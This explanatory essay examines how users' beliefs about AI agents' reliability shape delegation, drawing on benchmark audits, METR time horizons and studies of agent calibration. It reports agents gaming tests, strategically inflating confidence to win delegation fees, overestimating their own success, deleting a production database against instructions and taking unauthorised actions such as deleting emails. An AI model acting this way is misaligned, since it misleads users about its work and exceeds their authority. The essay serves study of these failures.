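# Perceived and actual reliability of AI agents in decisions to delegate

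## When a wrong belief about an agent changes the decision to delegate

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running programs or using a web browser. A system that finds a flight, fills in the passenger's details and pays for the ticket is an agent, while a chatbot that answers a question about flights is not. Agents now write software, manage databases and handle bookings, and their users have to decide which work to hand over.

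People decide whether to delegate based on what they believe the agent can do, and they may be wrong. In one randomized trial, experienced software developers thought that AI tools had sped up their work when the tools had slowed it down. But a wrong belief does not always lead to a wrong decision. Someone who thinks an agent succeeds seven times in ten, when it succeeds nine times in ten, would probably use it even if they knew the true rate. Whether the error matters depends on how much effort the task takes by hand, how much effort it takes to check the agent's work, and how much harm a failure would do.

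### Delegation, reliability and belief

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegated work goes wrong, counts a task as delegated once the user has given the agent the authority to carry it out. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, contrast delegation with consultation, in which a person asks an AI system for suggestions but keeps the decision. For example, a programmer consults an agent by asking for ways to fix a bug and then picking one, and delegates by telling the agent to fix the bug and letting the fix stand.

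Delegation also comes in degrees. An agent may have to ask before each step, or it may run under auto-approve, which lets it act without asking. The user may read every line of the result or only glance at it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* and found that respondents often wanted an agent to do a large part of the work while they kept oversight or the final say.

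An agent's reliability is the share of tasks of a given kind that it completes acceptably, and how consistently it does so over repeated runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks can have the same average success rate as one that fails at random. Their consistency score is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task over several runs. An agent that always completes half of its tasks and always fails the other half scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0, although both succeed half the time. A user can learn which tasks to delegate only to the first agent, because its failures are predictable.

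Perceived reliability is the success rate that the user believes the agent has. A perception gap is the difference between what the user believes and what is measured, whether that is the success rate, the time saved, as in the developers' trial, or the value of the output. An agent can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. An agent that completes 90 percent of its tasks saves no time if checking the work takes as long as doing it, and an office that produces twice as many reports gains little if nobody reads the extra ones.

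Beliefs about an agent's success can be wrong in calibration or in discrimination. Calibration is how well believed success rates match actual ones. If someone is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the tasks to which they give an 80 percent chance succeed. Discrimination is the ability to tell the tasks the agent will get right from those it will get wrong, whatever the average error. Researchers mostly apply these concepts to an AI system's own statements of confidence, but they also apply to the beliefs of the person using it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing the average error rate from knowing which answers are errors, and cites evidence that the two are only weakly related for many confidence scores.

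Suppose an accountant has ten supplier accounts to reconcile, and an agent would get five of them right. She gives the agent a 90 percent chance of success on each of those five and a 70 percent chance on each of the others. Her estimates average 80 percent when the agent's actual success rate is 50 percent, so she is poorly calibrated, but she has ranked every account the agent would get right above every account it would get wrong. Her colleague gives the agent a 50 percent chance on all ten. His estimates are perfectly calibrated, but he can't use them to choose which five to hand over.

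### The delegation threshold

Say that each account takes H minutes by hand. Delegating one costs c minutes for writing the instructions and checking the result, whether or not the agent succeeds. When the agent fails, the accountant does the job herself, which takes H minutes again, plus k minutes of cleanup to find and reverse the entries that the agent posted wrongly. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegation takes on average

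c + (1 − p)(H + k)

minutes of her time. This is less than H, and delegating pays, when

p > (c + k) / (H + k).

The right-hand side is the delegation threshold. With H = 60, c = 15 and k = 45, it is 60/105, or about 0.57. At that success rate, delegating takes her as much time on average as doing the task herself.

The threshold depends on the task as much as on the agent. If failures need no cleanup, k is zero and the threshold falls to c/H, here 0.25, so an agent that fails seven times in ten is still worth trying. (The cost equation in Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reduces to this case when checking catches every failure and the agent has no running costs.) If cleanup takes four hours, the threshold rises to 0.85. Slow checking also raises it. If prompting and checking take 45 minutes and cleanup time stays at its original value, the threshold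 is 0.86, and once c reaches H no agent is good enough. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents and between them, lists the severity of failure, the cost of execution and the difficulty of checking among the features of a task that matter for delegation. In the formula, severity affects k and difficulty of checking affects c.

With the threshold at 0.57, three users with three different wrong beliefs fare as follows.

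| True success rate | Believed success rate | Choice | Minutes the user expects | Minutes it takes | Better choice | Loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | Delegates | 41 | 67.5 | By hand, 60 | 7.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Works by hand | 60 | 60 | Delegate, 46.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Delegates | 46.5 | 25.5 | Delegate, 25.5 | 0 |

The optimist in the top row expects to save 19 minutes on each account but loses 7.5. The pessimist in the middle row loses nearly twice as much, although his belief is closer to the truth. His experience doesn't reveal the loss, because he sees only an ordinary hour of work. The user in the bottom row also underrates the agent by 20 points but loses no time.

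The size of a perception gap is a poor guide to the harm it does. A wrong belief causes a loss only when the believed rate and the true rate lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss is then the distance between the true rate and the threshold, multiplied by H + k, regardless of how far off the belief is. The optimist's forecast is off by 26 minutes a task, but his decision loses him 7.5 minutes a task. Treating the forecast error as the loss would overstate the harm by a factor of more than three.

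With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.7, the accountant delegates all ten accounts, five of which fail, and spends an average of 67.5 minutes on each. Her colleague, who is well calibrated but discriminates poorly, delegates none and spends 60. If the accountant learns that she is 30 points too optimistic across the board, her beliefs become 0.6 and 0.4. She then delegates only the five accounts that the agent gets right, and her average drops to 37.5 minutes. Information about the agent's average reliability will not help the colleague, because he already has it right. Poor calibration can therefore be corrected with a single number when discrimination is good. Correcting poor discrimination requires information about particular tasks, and there is none if the agent's failures are random.

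Users can also be wrong about quantities in the formula other than the agent's success rate. A user who thinks that prompting and checking take five minutes, when they take fifteen, will use a threshold of 0.48 instead of 0.57, and so will delegate to an agent with a success rate of 0.5 even if they know that rate exactly. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), a chapter on when operators choose machines over manual control, attributes some bad choices to people misjudging how useful the automated and manual alternatives are, or failing to notice that they have both.

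Some over-delegation involves no wrong belief. Huang and colleagues model a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how carefully to check, and an employer who is affected by the results. In their illustrative setting, the worker succeeds at a task 75 percent of the time and the AI system 65 percent. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units of effort to the worker, so the ten-point drop in the success rate is worth 1.4 units. The worker therefore does better by delegating without checking whenever doing the task by hand would take more than 1.4 units of effort. The employer values the difference between success and failure at 26 units and bears only a fraction of the worker's effort. Unchecked delegation leaves the employer worse off for every task in the model, even when it benefits the worker.

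Errors in belief also affect the decision to delegate. If the worker in this setting thinks the system's success rate is 70 percent instead of 65, the effort at which unchecked delegation becomes attractive halves, from 1.4 units to 0.7. If he thinks it is 60 percent, that effort rises to 2.1. Huang and colleagues find that overestimating the system's reliability widens the range of workers whose output gets worse with AI, while underestimating it widens the range who keep working by hand, which reduces both the gains and the harms. This is a mathematical result about rational workers with chosen parameters, so it is not evidence of how often real workers resemble them. But it is a reason not to infer that someone who relies on a poor agent has a false belief about it.

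Their model also makes explicit that the best choice changes abruptly at a threshold, as it does in the simple threshold rule. For a given kind of task, a user whose belief is 0.58 should delegate every time, and one whose belief is 0.56 should never delegate. Two people doing the same job can therefore behave very differently because of a small difference in belief. Near the threshold, this has almost no effect on the users' own payoffs, though an employer with more at stake may notice it. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the amount delegated, the abrupt change becomes a range of partial delegation.

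### Misuse and disuse

Psychologists and engineers knew both kinds of mistake from autopilots and control rooms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named them misuse and disuse, and the field still uses those terms. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation that would have helped. Their third term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a function without regard to the people who have to work with the result. The threshold is of little use there, since the operator has no choice to make. For AI agents, the corresponding terms are over-reliance, which is delegating or accepting work when the agent's performance does not justify it, and under-reliance, which is declining to do so when it does.

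Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, in which sensible people ignore a good machine. False alarms often arise because whoever set the alarm's sensitivity did not consider how rare the danger was. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and an alarm never misses it but also sounds in one percent of normal hours. About 100 of every 101 alarms will be false. The alarm classifies 99 percent of hours correctly, but an operator who has learned to switch it off is right that its warnings are almost always false.

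Lee and See's 2004 review of research on reliance, *Trust in automation*, describes cases in which people trusted automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take over while the autopilot flew the aircraft into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which reduced the benefits of the automation. Lee and See advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

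Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine and still work by hand because there is no time to set it up or because setup takes more effort than it saves. The threshold allows for this too, since a user can think highly of an agent and have good reason not to use it for a ten-minute job. Lee and See also use three terms to describe how trust can fail to match capability. Calibration has roughly the meaning given above. Resolution is close to discrimination, and it is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time or to the system as a whole.

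Some studies in Lee and See's review suggest that trust falls quickly once reliability drops below a certain level, with estimates of that level including 90, 70 and 60 percent. Lee and See conclude that it depends heavily on the system and the context. These studies measured trust, not whether delegating was worthwhile, so the threshold for delegating cannot be assumed to explain their results. Still, it would be surprising if the same reliability were enough for every system, since cleaning up after an error can take a minute on one and a day on another.

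The machines in this literature mostly did one thing, such as control a pump, so an operator could form a single belief about how reliable each one was. An agent accepts almost any instruction, and its success rate may be 0.9 for one kind of task and 0.3 for another. Specificity, the degree to which trust is matched to a particular function of a system, was treated as a refinement in 2004, but it is the main difficulty for someone who delegates to agents.

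### Why wrong beliefs last

One would expect experience to correct these errors. The optimist in the table delegates account after account, half of them fail, and sooner or later he should notice. He will if he catches every failure. Suppose that he notices only a share d. Failures make up a share 1 − p of his tasks, he notices d(1 − p), and the success rate he sees is

1 − d(1 − p).

If an agent gets 50 of 100 accounts wrong and the person checking its work finds 25 of those errors, 75 accounts look correct. The agent appears to be 75% reliable when it is 50% reliable.

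His careful time records seem to confirm his mistaken belief that the agent has a 0.75 success rate. He spends 15 minutes on each account and another 105 on each of the twenty-five failures he finds, which averages 41 minutes per account, as he expected. The other twenty-five failures turn up at the year-end audit or when a supplier complains, and the time spent on them is recorded as audit work or a supplier dispute. If each also takes 105 minutes, the true average is the 67.5 minutes in the table, and it may well be higher if failures found late take longer to fix.

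A user doesn't have to be especially careless to keep delegating at a loss. If the agent's success rate is p = 0.5 and the threshold for delegating is 0.57, the agent will appear to be above the threshold to a user who misses more than one failure in seven. A user who catches 80 percent of failures, for example, sees a success rate of 0.6 and continues to delegate.

Experiments are needed to measure d in practice, and Huang and colleagues offer one worked case. They used data on clinicians who read patient images with and without an AI system's output, and counted a reading as a success if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. One clinician succeeded in 44.7 percent of 38 cases alone and 39.5 percent with the system, while the system alone succeeded in 36.8 percent. The clinician took about a third less time with the system. Under the assumptions of their model, the clinician caught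 roughly 9 percent of the system's errors. That estimate deserves little weight, because the gap between the system alone and the clinician using it is a single case, and the system gave advice instead of acting. Huang and colleagues present it as a demonstration of how to fit the model to data. The example is instructive because the clinician read faster with the system but slightly less accurately.

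Research on older automation gives better evidence that d falls in the conditions under which people delegate. Lee and See report experiments in which operators whose only job was to watch an automated system detected almost all of its failures, while operators who also had other tasks, and a highly reliable system to watch, missed failures. The result held with experienced pilots and with rare faults. People delegate to an agent so that they can do something else meanwhile, so most of them are in the position of the busy operators. Ten minutes of manual control midway through one such experiment substantially improved the detection of later failures, which suggests that the operators still had the skill but their attention had gone elsewhere.

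Trust also affects how much users check, and checking affects how much they trust. Lee and See note that operators may monitor a highly trusted system less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. In the formula, a user who sees a reliability of 0.75 and then checks less, until he catches only three failures in ten, will see 0.85 from the same agent. Checking takes time, so a sensible user stops before catching every failure, but checking less also removes some of the evidence he used to decide how much to check.

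Underestimates last for a simpler reason, which is that a user who never delegates a task gets no feedback about how well the agent does it. Lee and See describe this loop for older machines. An operator who distrusts a system does not use it, so he learns little about what it can do and has no chance to build trust in it. They add that the problem is worse for automation that acts than for automation that informs. An operator can judge a display of suggested targets without relying on it, but he cannot judge an automatic pump controller while running the pump by hand. The same difficulty applies to AI agents, because they act. The pessimist in the table, who believes the agent's success rate is 0.5 when it is 0.7, loses 13.5 minutes per task for as long as he does not try it again. If the agent improves to 0.9 in the meantime, his loss grows to 34.5 minutes per task, but he sees no sign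 of it.

Even complete and honest feedback corrects beliefs slowly. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work through grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI system whose accuracy on each was fixed in advance. Participants moved their beliefs in the right direction after each result, but at about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Suppose the optimist now catches every failure, and his initial belief of 0.75 carries the weight of eight past tasks, six of them successes. If results come in at the agent's true rate of 0.5, a strict Bayesian needs more than twenty further tasks before his belief falls below 0.57, and someone who moves only half as far after each result needs more than ninety.

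The participants also carried their beliefs over from one kind of task to the next. A belief ten points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief three to four points higher on the next, although accuracy on one task did not predict accuracy on the other. Someone whose agent drafts emails well will therefore start out trusting it with the accounts somewhat more than the emails justify. Participants in this experiment accepted or rejected single pre-scripted outputs and did not supervise long pieces of agent work. The experiment therefore leaves open how fast beliefs change when feedback is late or ambiguous, though slower change seems more likely.

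### What the threshold leaves out

The formula counts only minutes of the user's time, but people have other reasons to keep a task. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues of 45 possible uses of agents in work and daily life, respondents who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling were less inclined to automate it. Someone who declines an agent's meal plan because he likes cooking is not under-reliant in any useful sense, but a researcher who sees only the refusal cannot tell him from the pessimist in the table.

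Learning can be a reason to delegate a task or to keep doing it oneself. Doing the accounts by hand maintains the skill the accountant needs to check an agent's version, and a long run of delegation may raise c or lower d without her noticing. But delegating also teaches her about the agent, which can make it worth trying even below the threshold. Lee and See mention operators who knowingly accept worse performance for a while to find out how a system behaves. The pessimist would lose little time on a few trial runs. At his own estimate of 0.5, he expects to lose 7.5 minutes on each, and if he turns out to be wrong, he saves 13.5 minutes on every later task.

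The formula also leaves out the agent's running time. For a user who waits for the agent to finish, c should include the waiting time. A user who starts five agents at once avoids the wait and may get far more done in a day than the formula implies, but then has five results to check and may miss failures, as busy operators do.

The formula also assumes that the user always succeeds by hand. If she sometimes fails, a less reliable agent can still be worth using. People are poor judges of how their own reliability compares with that of automation. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. The threshold also falls if the agent's failed attempts leave usable work. In the example, it falls from 0.57 to 0.52 if that work cuts the redo by a fifth.

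The most serious omission is the rare catastrophic failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), an overview of methods for measuring and improving reliability, describes agents' failures as mostly benign and occasionally catastrophic, and k is an average over both kinds. Suppose 99 failures in 100 take the usual 45 minutes to clean up and the other takes 200 hours. Then k is 165 minutes, and the threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.80. A user who has cleaned up after fifty failures still has a 60 percent chance of never having seen a catastrophic one. That user will estimate k at 45 minutes and may keep delegating to an agent below the 0.80 threshold.

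Rabanser and colleagues cite a case of this sort, in which the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They treat safety as a hard constraint and leave it out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent would look fine on average. A user can do the equivalent by deciding what the agent may touch before asking how often it succeeds. An agent that works on a copy of the ledger may still fail half the time, but its worst failure does no more harm than an ordinary one, so the decision to delegate again depends on whether p meets the threshold.

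## How reliable agents are, and what their test scores and own reports tell users

Few people have run an agent on fifty of their own tasks and checked every result, so most users who want to compare its success rate with the delegation threshold rely on published test scores or the agent's reports about its own work. A test score depends on which tasks the testers chose, what they counted as success and how often they ran the agent. Agents' own estimates of their success are mostly too high.

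### Time horizons

One of the most widely quoted scores is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. It comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task, looks for signs of cheating, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. A horizon does not show how long the agent works or how much time it saves.

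Using its older task set, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, succeeds 50 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes and 80 percent of the time on tasks that take 27 minutes. The curve through those two points implies a success rate of roughly 70 percent on one-hour tasks. A user who requires 80 percent success needs the 27-minute figure, and would badly overrate the agent by assuming it can handle tasks of nearly five hours.

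An even chance of success can be enough, though. On a five-hour task with the accountant's 15 minutes of instructing and checking and 45 minutes of cleanup, the threshold falls to 0.17, so Opus 4.5 would be well worth trying. But 15 minutes is very little time to check five hours' worth of work.

METR publishes no time horizon for users who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred. It explains that measuring one at 99 percent reliability would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

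Horizon estimates also change with the method. When METR (2026) switched to a larger task suite, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11 percent and its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55 percent, while those for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, though the models themselves had not changed. Errors in the human completion times also affect the estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a five-hour horizon could really be about two hours, or more than eleven. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The trend is therefore more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves,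 which are what a user needs when deciding what to delegate today.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. An increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

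How cheating is scored can matter more than any of this. In June 2026 METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the test. For a user who wants the work done, those runs are failures, which favours the lowest figure. A higher figure could be justified because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task properly. But METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures show little more than that the agent was too capable for the test to measure.

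METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that a program can check. The people who supply the human completion times have no background in the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found models weaker where the work called for judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

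In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI to argue that agents handle much shorter tasks in real research work than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest, and that the gap is growing. This suggests that a time horizon measured on tidy tasks is a poor forecast for untidy ones. It does not show that METR is wrong about its own suite, because the internal work involved different tasks.

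### Passing the tests and being usable

Benchmarks, the standard task sets developers use to compare models, mostly rely on a program to decide whether an agent has succeeded. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 reported problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the agent changes the code, and automated tests determine whether the change counts as a fix.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 patches written by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. Even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed.

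METR also showed the maintainers 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each agent's merge rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34 percent of its patches accepted scores 50 percent. The automated scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than these adjusted merge rates and 35 points higher than the unadjusted ones.

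Some rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which a maintainer might have fixed in a few minutes. To see whether these small flaws explained the lower scores, METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable. Scores were still roughly half those from the automated tests.

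METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work, because they had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise a patch after review. METR also thinks that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The study covers only three projects and models released up to late 2025. But its conditions match those of a user who gives an agent a task, sees the tests pass and accepts the result. That user would consider the agent about twice as reliable as a maintainer would.

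Tests can also fail correct work. In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark it had recommended after finding that SWE-bench Verified no longer gave a meaningful signal. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents confirmed 200 of them, and experienced software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

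Two of the faults make agents look worse than they are. Some tests require implementation details that the instructions don't mention, and some instructions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce. A third fault makes agents look better than they are, because the tests check too little and pass incomplete fixes. This was the main problem in 9.4 percent of all the tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1 percent according to the AI-assisted review. In a fourth group of tasks, the instructions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

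The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Passing a broken task is weak evidence of skill, because the test may have checked too little or the agent may have happened to meet a requirement that nobody had stated.

No fixed adjustment can turn a benchmark score into a usable success rate, because some scores are too high and others too low. The tests in METR's study were seldom too strict. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. On SWE-bench Pro, strict tests and vague instructions were common, so a user who trusted a low score could wrongly decide not to delegate.

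### Consistency over repeated runs

To see whether agents that complete a task once can do it again, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on tasks from two benchmarks, five times per task. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench has 50 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking, but they used only 26 because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Their overall reliability score averages an agent's consistency, its robustness to changed conditions, and how well its stated confidence predicts its results.

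Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Part of the reason reliability didn't improve more is that most models already coped well with failing tools and changed data formats. But outcome consistency stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones.

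Many agents also gave different results when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. A colleague may therefore be right that an agent handles a certain job, yet the agent may fail when a user asks for the same thing in other words.

On some tasks failures are more regular than this. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of software tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These results give a score of at least 0.67 on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Running a task again would help only in the mixed group. For the others, the user needs to know beforehand which group the task belongs to, and an obvious way to find out is to ask the agent.

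### What agents predict about their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability of success. Before the work began, the second agent could read the code and the task description. During the work it saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In one variant it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table gives average estimates and actual success rates in percent.

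| Model | Actual success | Before | Quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

Every estimate was too high except Claude's at the three-quarter mark. Estimates fell as the work went on, but by about as much on tasks that the agent went on to solve as on tasks that it failed. A user who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore abandon tasks it would have solved as well as tasks it would have failed.

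The estimates also did a poor job of separating successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The three models scored between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work, and between 0.51 and 0.58 afterward, when shown the patch. All three scores fell, though no single drop was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from how difficult the task was. In one case, an agent estimated a 45 percent chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. Another agent, shown the patch, raised the estimate to 82 percent because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

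Telling the agent to look for bugs brought the estimates closer to the truth, but for GPT it lowered them by the same amount on successes and failures. A user could have got the same benefit by subtracting a constant, and would still not know which tasks to hand over. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failures, but the effect was not statistically significant.

The success rates in this experiment come from the benchmark that OpenAI later found faulty, so the tests may account for some of the apparent overconfidence. In the most favourable case for the agents, 30 of the 100 tasks are broken and the tests rejected a correct patch on every one. GPT's true success rate would then be 65 percent, Gemini's 52 and Claude's 57. Their estimates after the work, 73, 77 and 61 percent, would still be too high, though Claude's only slightly. The faulty tests also make the measure of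 discrimination less accurate, because an agent gets no credit for confidence in a correct patch that the tests marked as a failure.

Rabanser and colleagues found more encouraging results on calibration. Recent models had improved noticeably, and Claude models, including the same Opus 4.5, were particularly well calibrated. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing, on tasks unlike the long code changes in SWE-bench Pro. Good calibration on one kind of task therefore seems to be a weak reason to expect it on another. Discrimination had improved on their customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

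### When exaggeration pays

These experiments gave the agents no reason to exaggerate. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses an agent that has a reason to, because it earns a fee each time the user delegates.

In each round of the game, the user has a task. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the agent a fee that costs her less than the effort. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, and so knows its true chance of success. It then reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeded and revises her opinion of its honesty and ability. Otherwise, she learns nothing about it.

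Suppose a user values a finished task at 100 and the effort of doing it herself at 40, and the agent's fee is 10. She gets 60 from doing the task herself, so delegating is better when the agent's chance of success is above 0.70. Suppose also that half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and that the agent succeeds on 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones. If the agent's reports are honest, she delegates only the easy tasks and gets an average of 80 from each instead of 60.

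Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is never an equilibrium of the two-round game, meaning a state in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. If a user believed every report, she would attribute an agent's failure after reporting high confidence to bad luck, because honest agents sometimes fail on easy tasks too. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and lose nothing when it failed.

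How much a strategic agent exaggerates depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it claims high confidence on every hard task. If a single failure would lose the user's trust, it still does this when the current fee matters enough to it compared with the next one, and otherwise it exaggerates on only some hard tasks. It can also under-report its confidence, but only if the user thinks that honest agents are a minority.

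Arghal and colleagues then put a large language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so that ignorance could not explain a false report. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on present fees, the model reported high confidence on 56 percent of the hard tasks and 98 percent of the easy ones. In the combinations where the only equilibrium was to exaggerate on every hard task, it exaggerated on 72 percent of the hard tasks.

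The model held back from exaggerating more because it underestimated the user's trust. On average, it estimated a 68 percent chance that she would delegate after a high report, although she was certain to. When its next fee was guaranteed, it predicted that it would receive less than half of that fee. Given those estimates, its choices were consistent with its own stated payoffs 95 percent of the time. A model that estimated its user's trust more accurately would presumably exaggerate more.

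In the worked example, suppose that every agent misreports at the measured rates. About 64 percent of high reports then come from easy tasks, and the success rate after a high report is 68 percent, just below the user's threshold. A user who keeps believing the reports ends up slightly worse off than if she had no agent. One who understands them perfectly stops delegating, so she also loses the gain on the easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues made a similar calculation over all the user beliefs they tested. They found that a user who takes the reports at face value loses 68 percent of what she would have gained from an honest agent. She cannot recover about 71 percent of that loss, however well she interprets the reports, because they no longer contain the information she needs.

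The pattern also appeared when the model estimated its own chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 points outside the game and by 19 inside it. When it reported confidence of 90 percent or more, its accuracy was 87 percent outside the game and 74 percent inside it.

The game models the user as a mathematical rule and leaves out the confidence that people infer from an AI system's manner. The experiment shows how a model behaves when told that it benefits from delegation. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback could unintentionally create such an incentive, but they did not test this, so the result is not evidence that agents on the market inflate their confidence to win work.

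### Tasks completed beyond the user's permission

An agent can finish a task, truthfully report its success and still have done something the user never allowed. In an example from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a woman asks an agent which of her emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a sensible list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some messages.

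Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which agents overstepped their instructions and built 286 tasks from them. For each task, they defined what counted as completion and, separately, which actions the user had not authorized. They ran four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The test environment did not block the unauthorized actions, and the agent could always complete the task without them.

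Agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2 percent of runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations. They completed the task in 92 percent of runs, but took an unauthorised action in 19.1 percent of those, so only about 75 percent of all runs were completed without one. Completion rates and rates of unauthorised action were uncorrelated across the combinations. GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, completed about 95 percent of its tasks, but the three combinations with the highest rates of completing tasks while taking unauthorised actions all included it.

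A success score misses this overstepping because it depends on whether the requested result exists at the end. The list of emails is equally good whether or not the agent deleted anything while compiling it. Tests for harmful behaviour would also miss much of the overstepping, since 36.6 percent of it occurred in tasks where the unauthorised act did no direct harm to safety or privacy.

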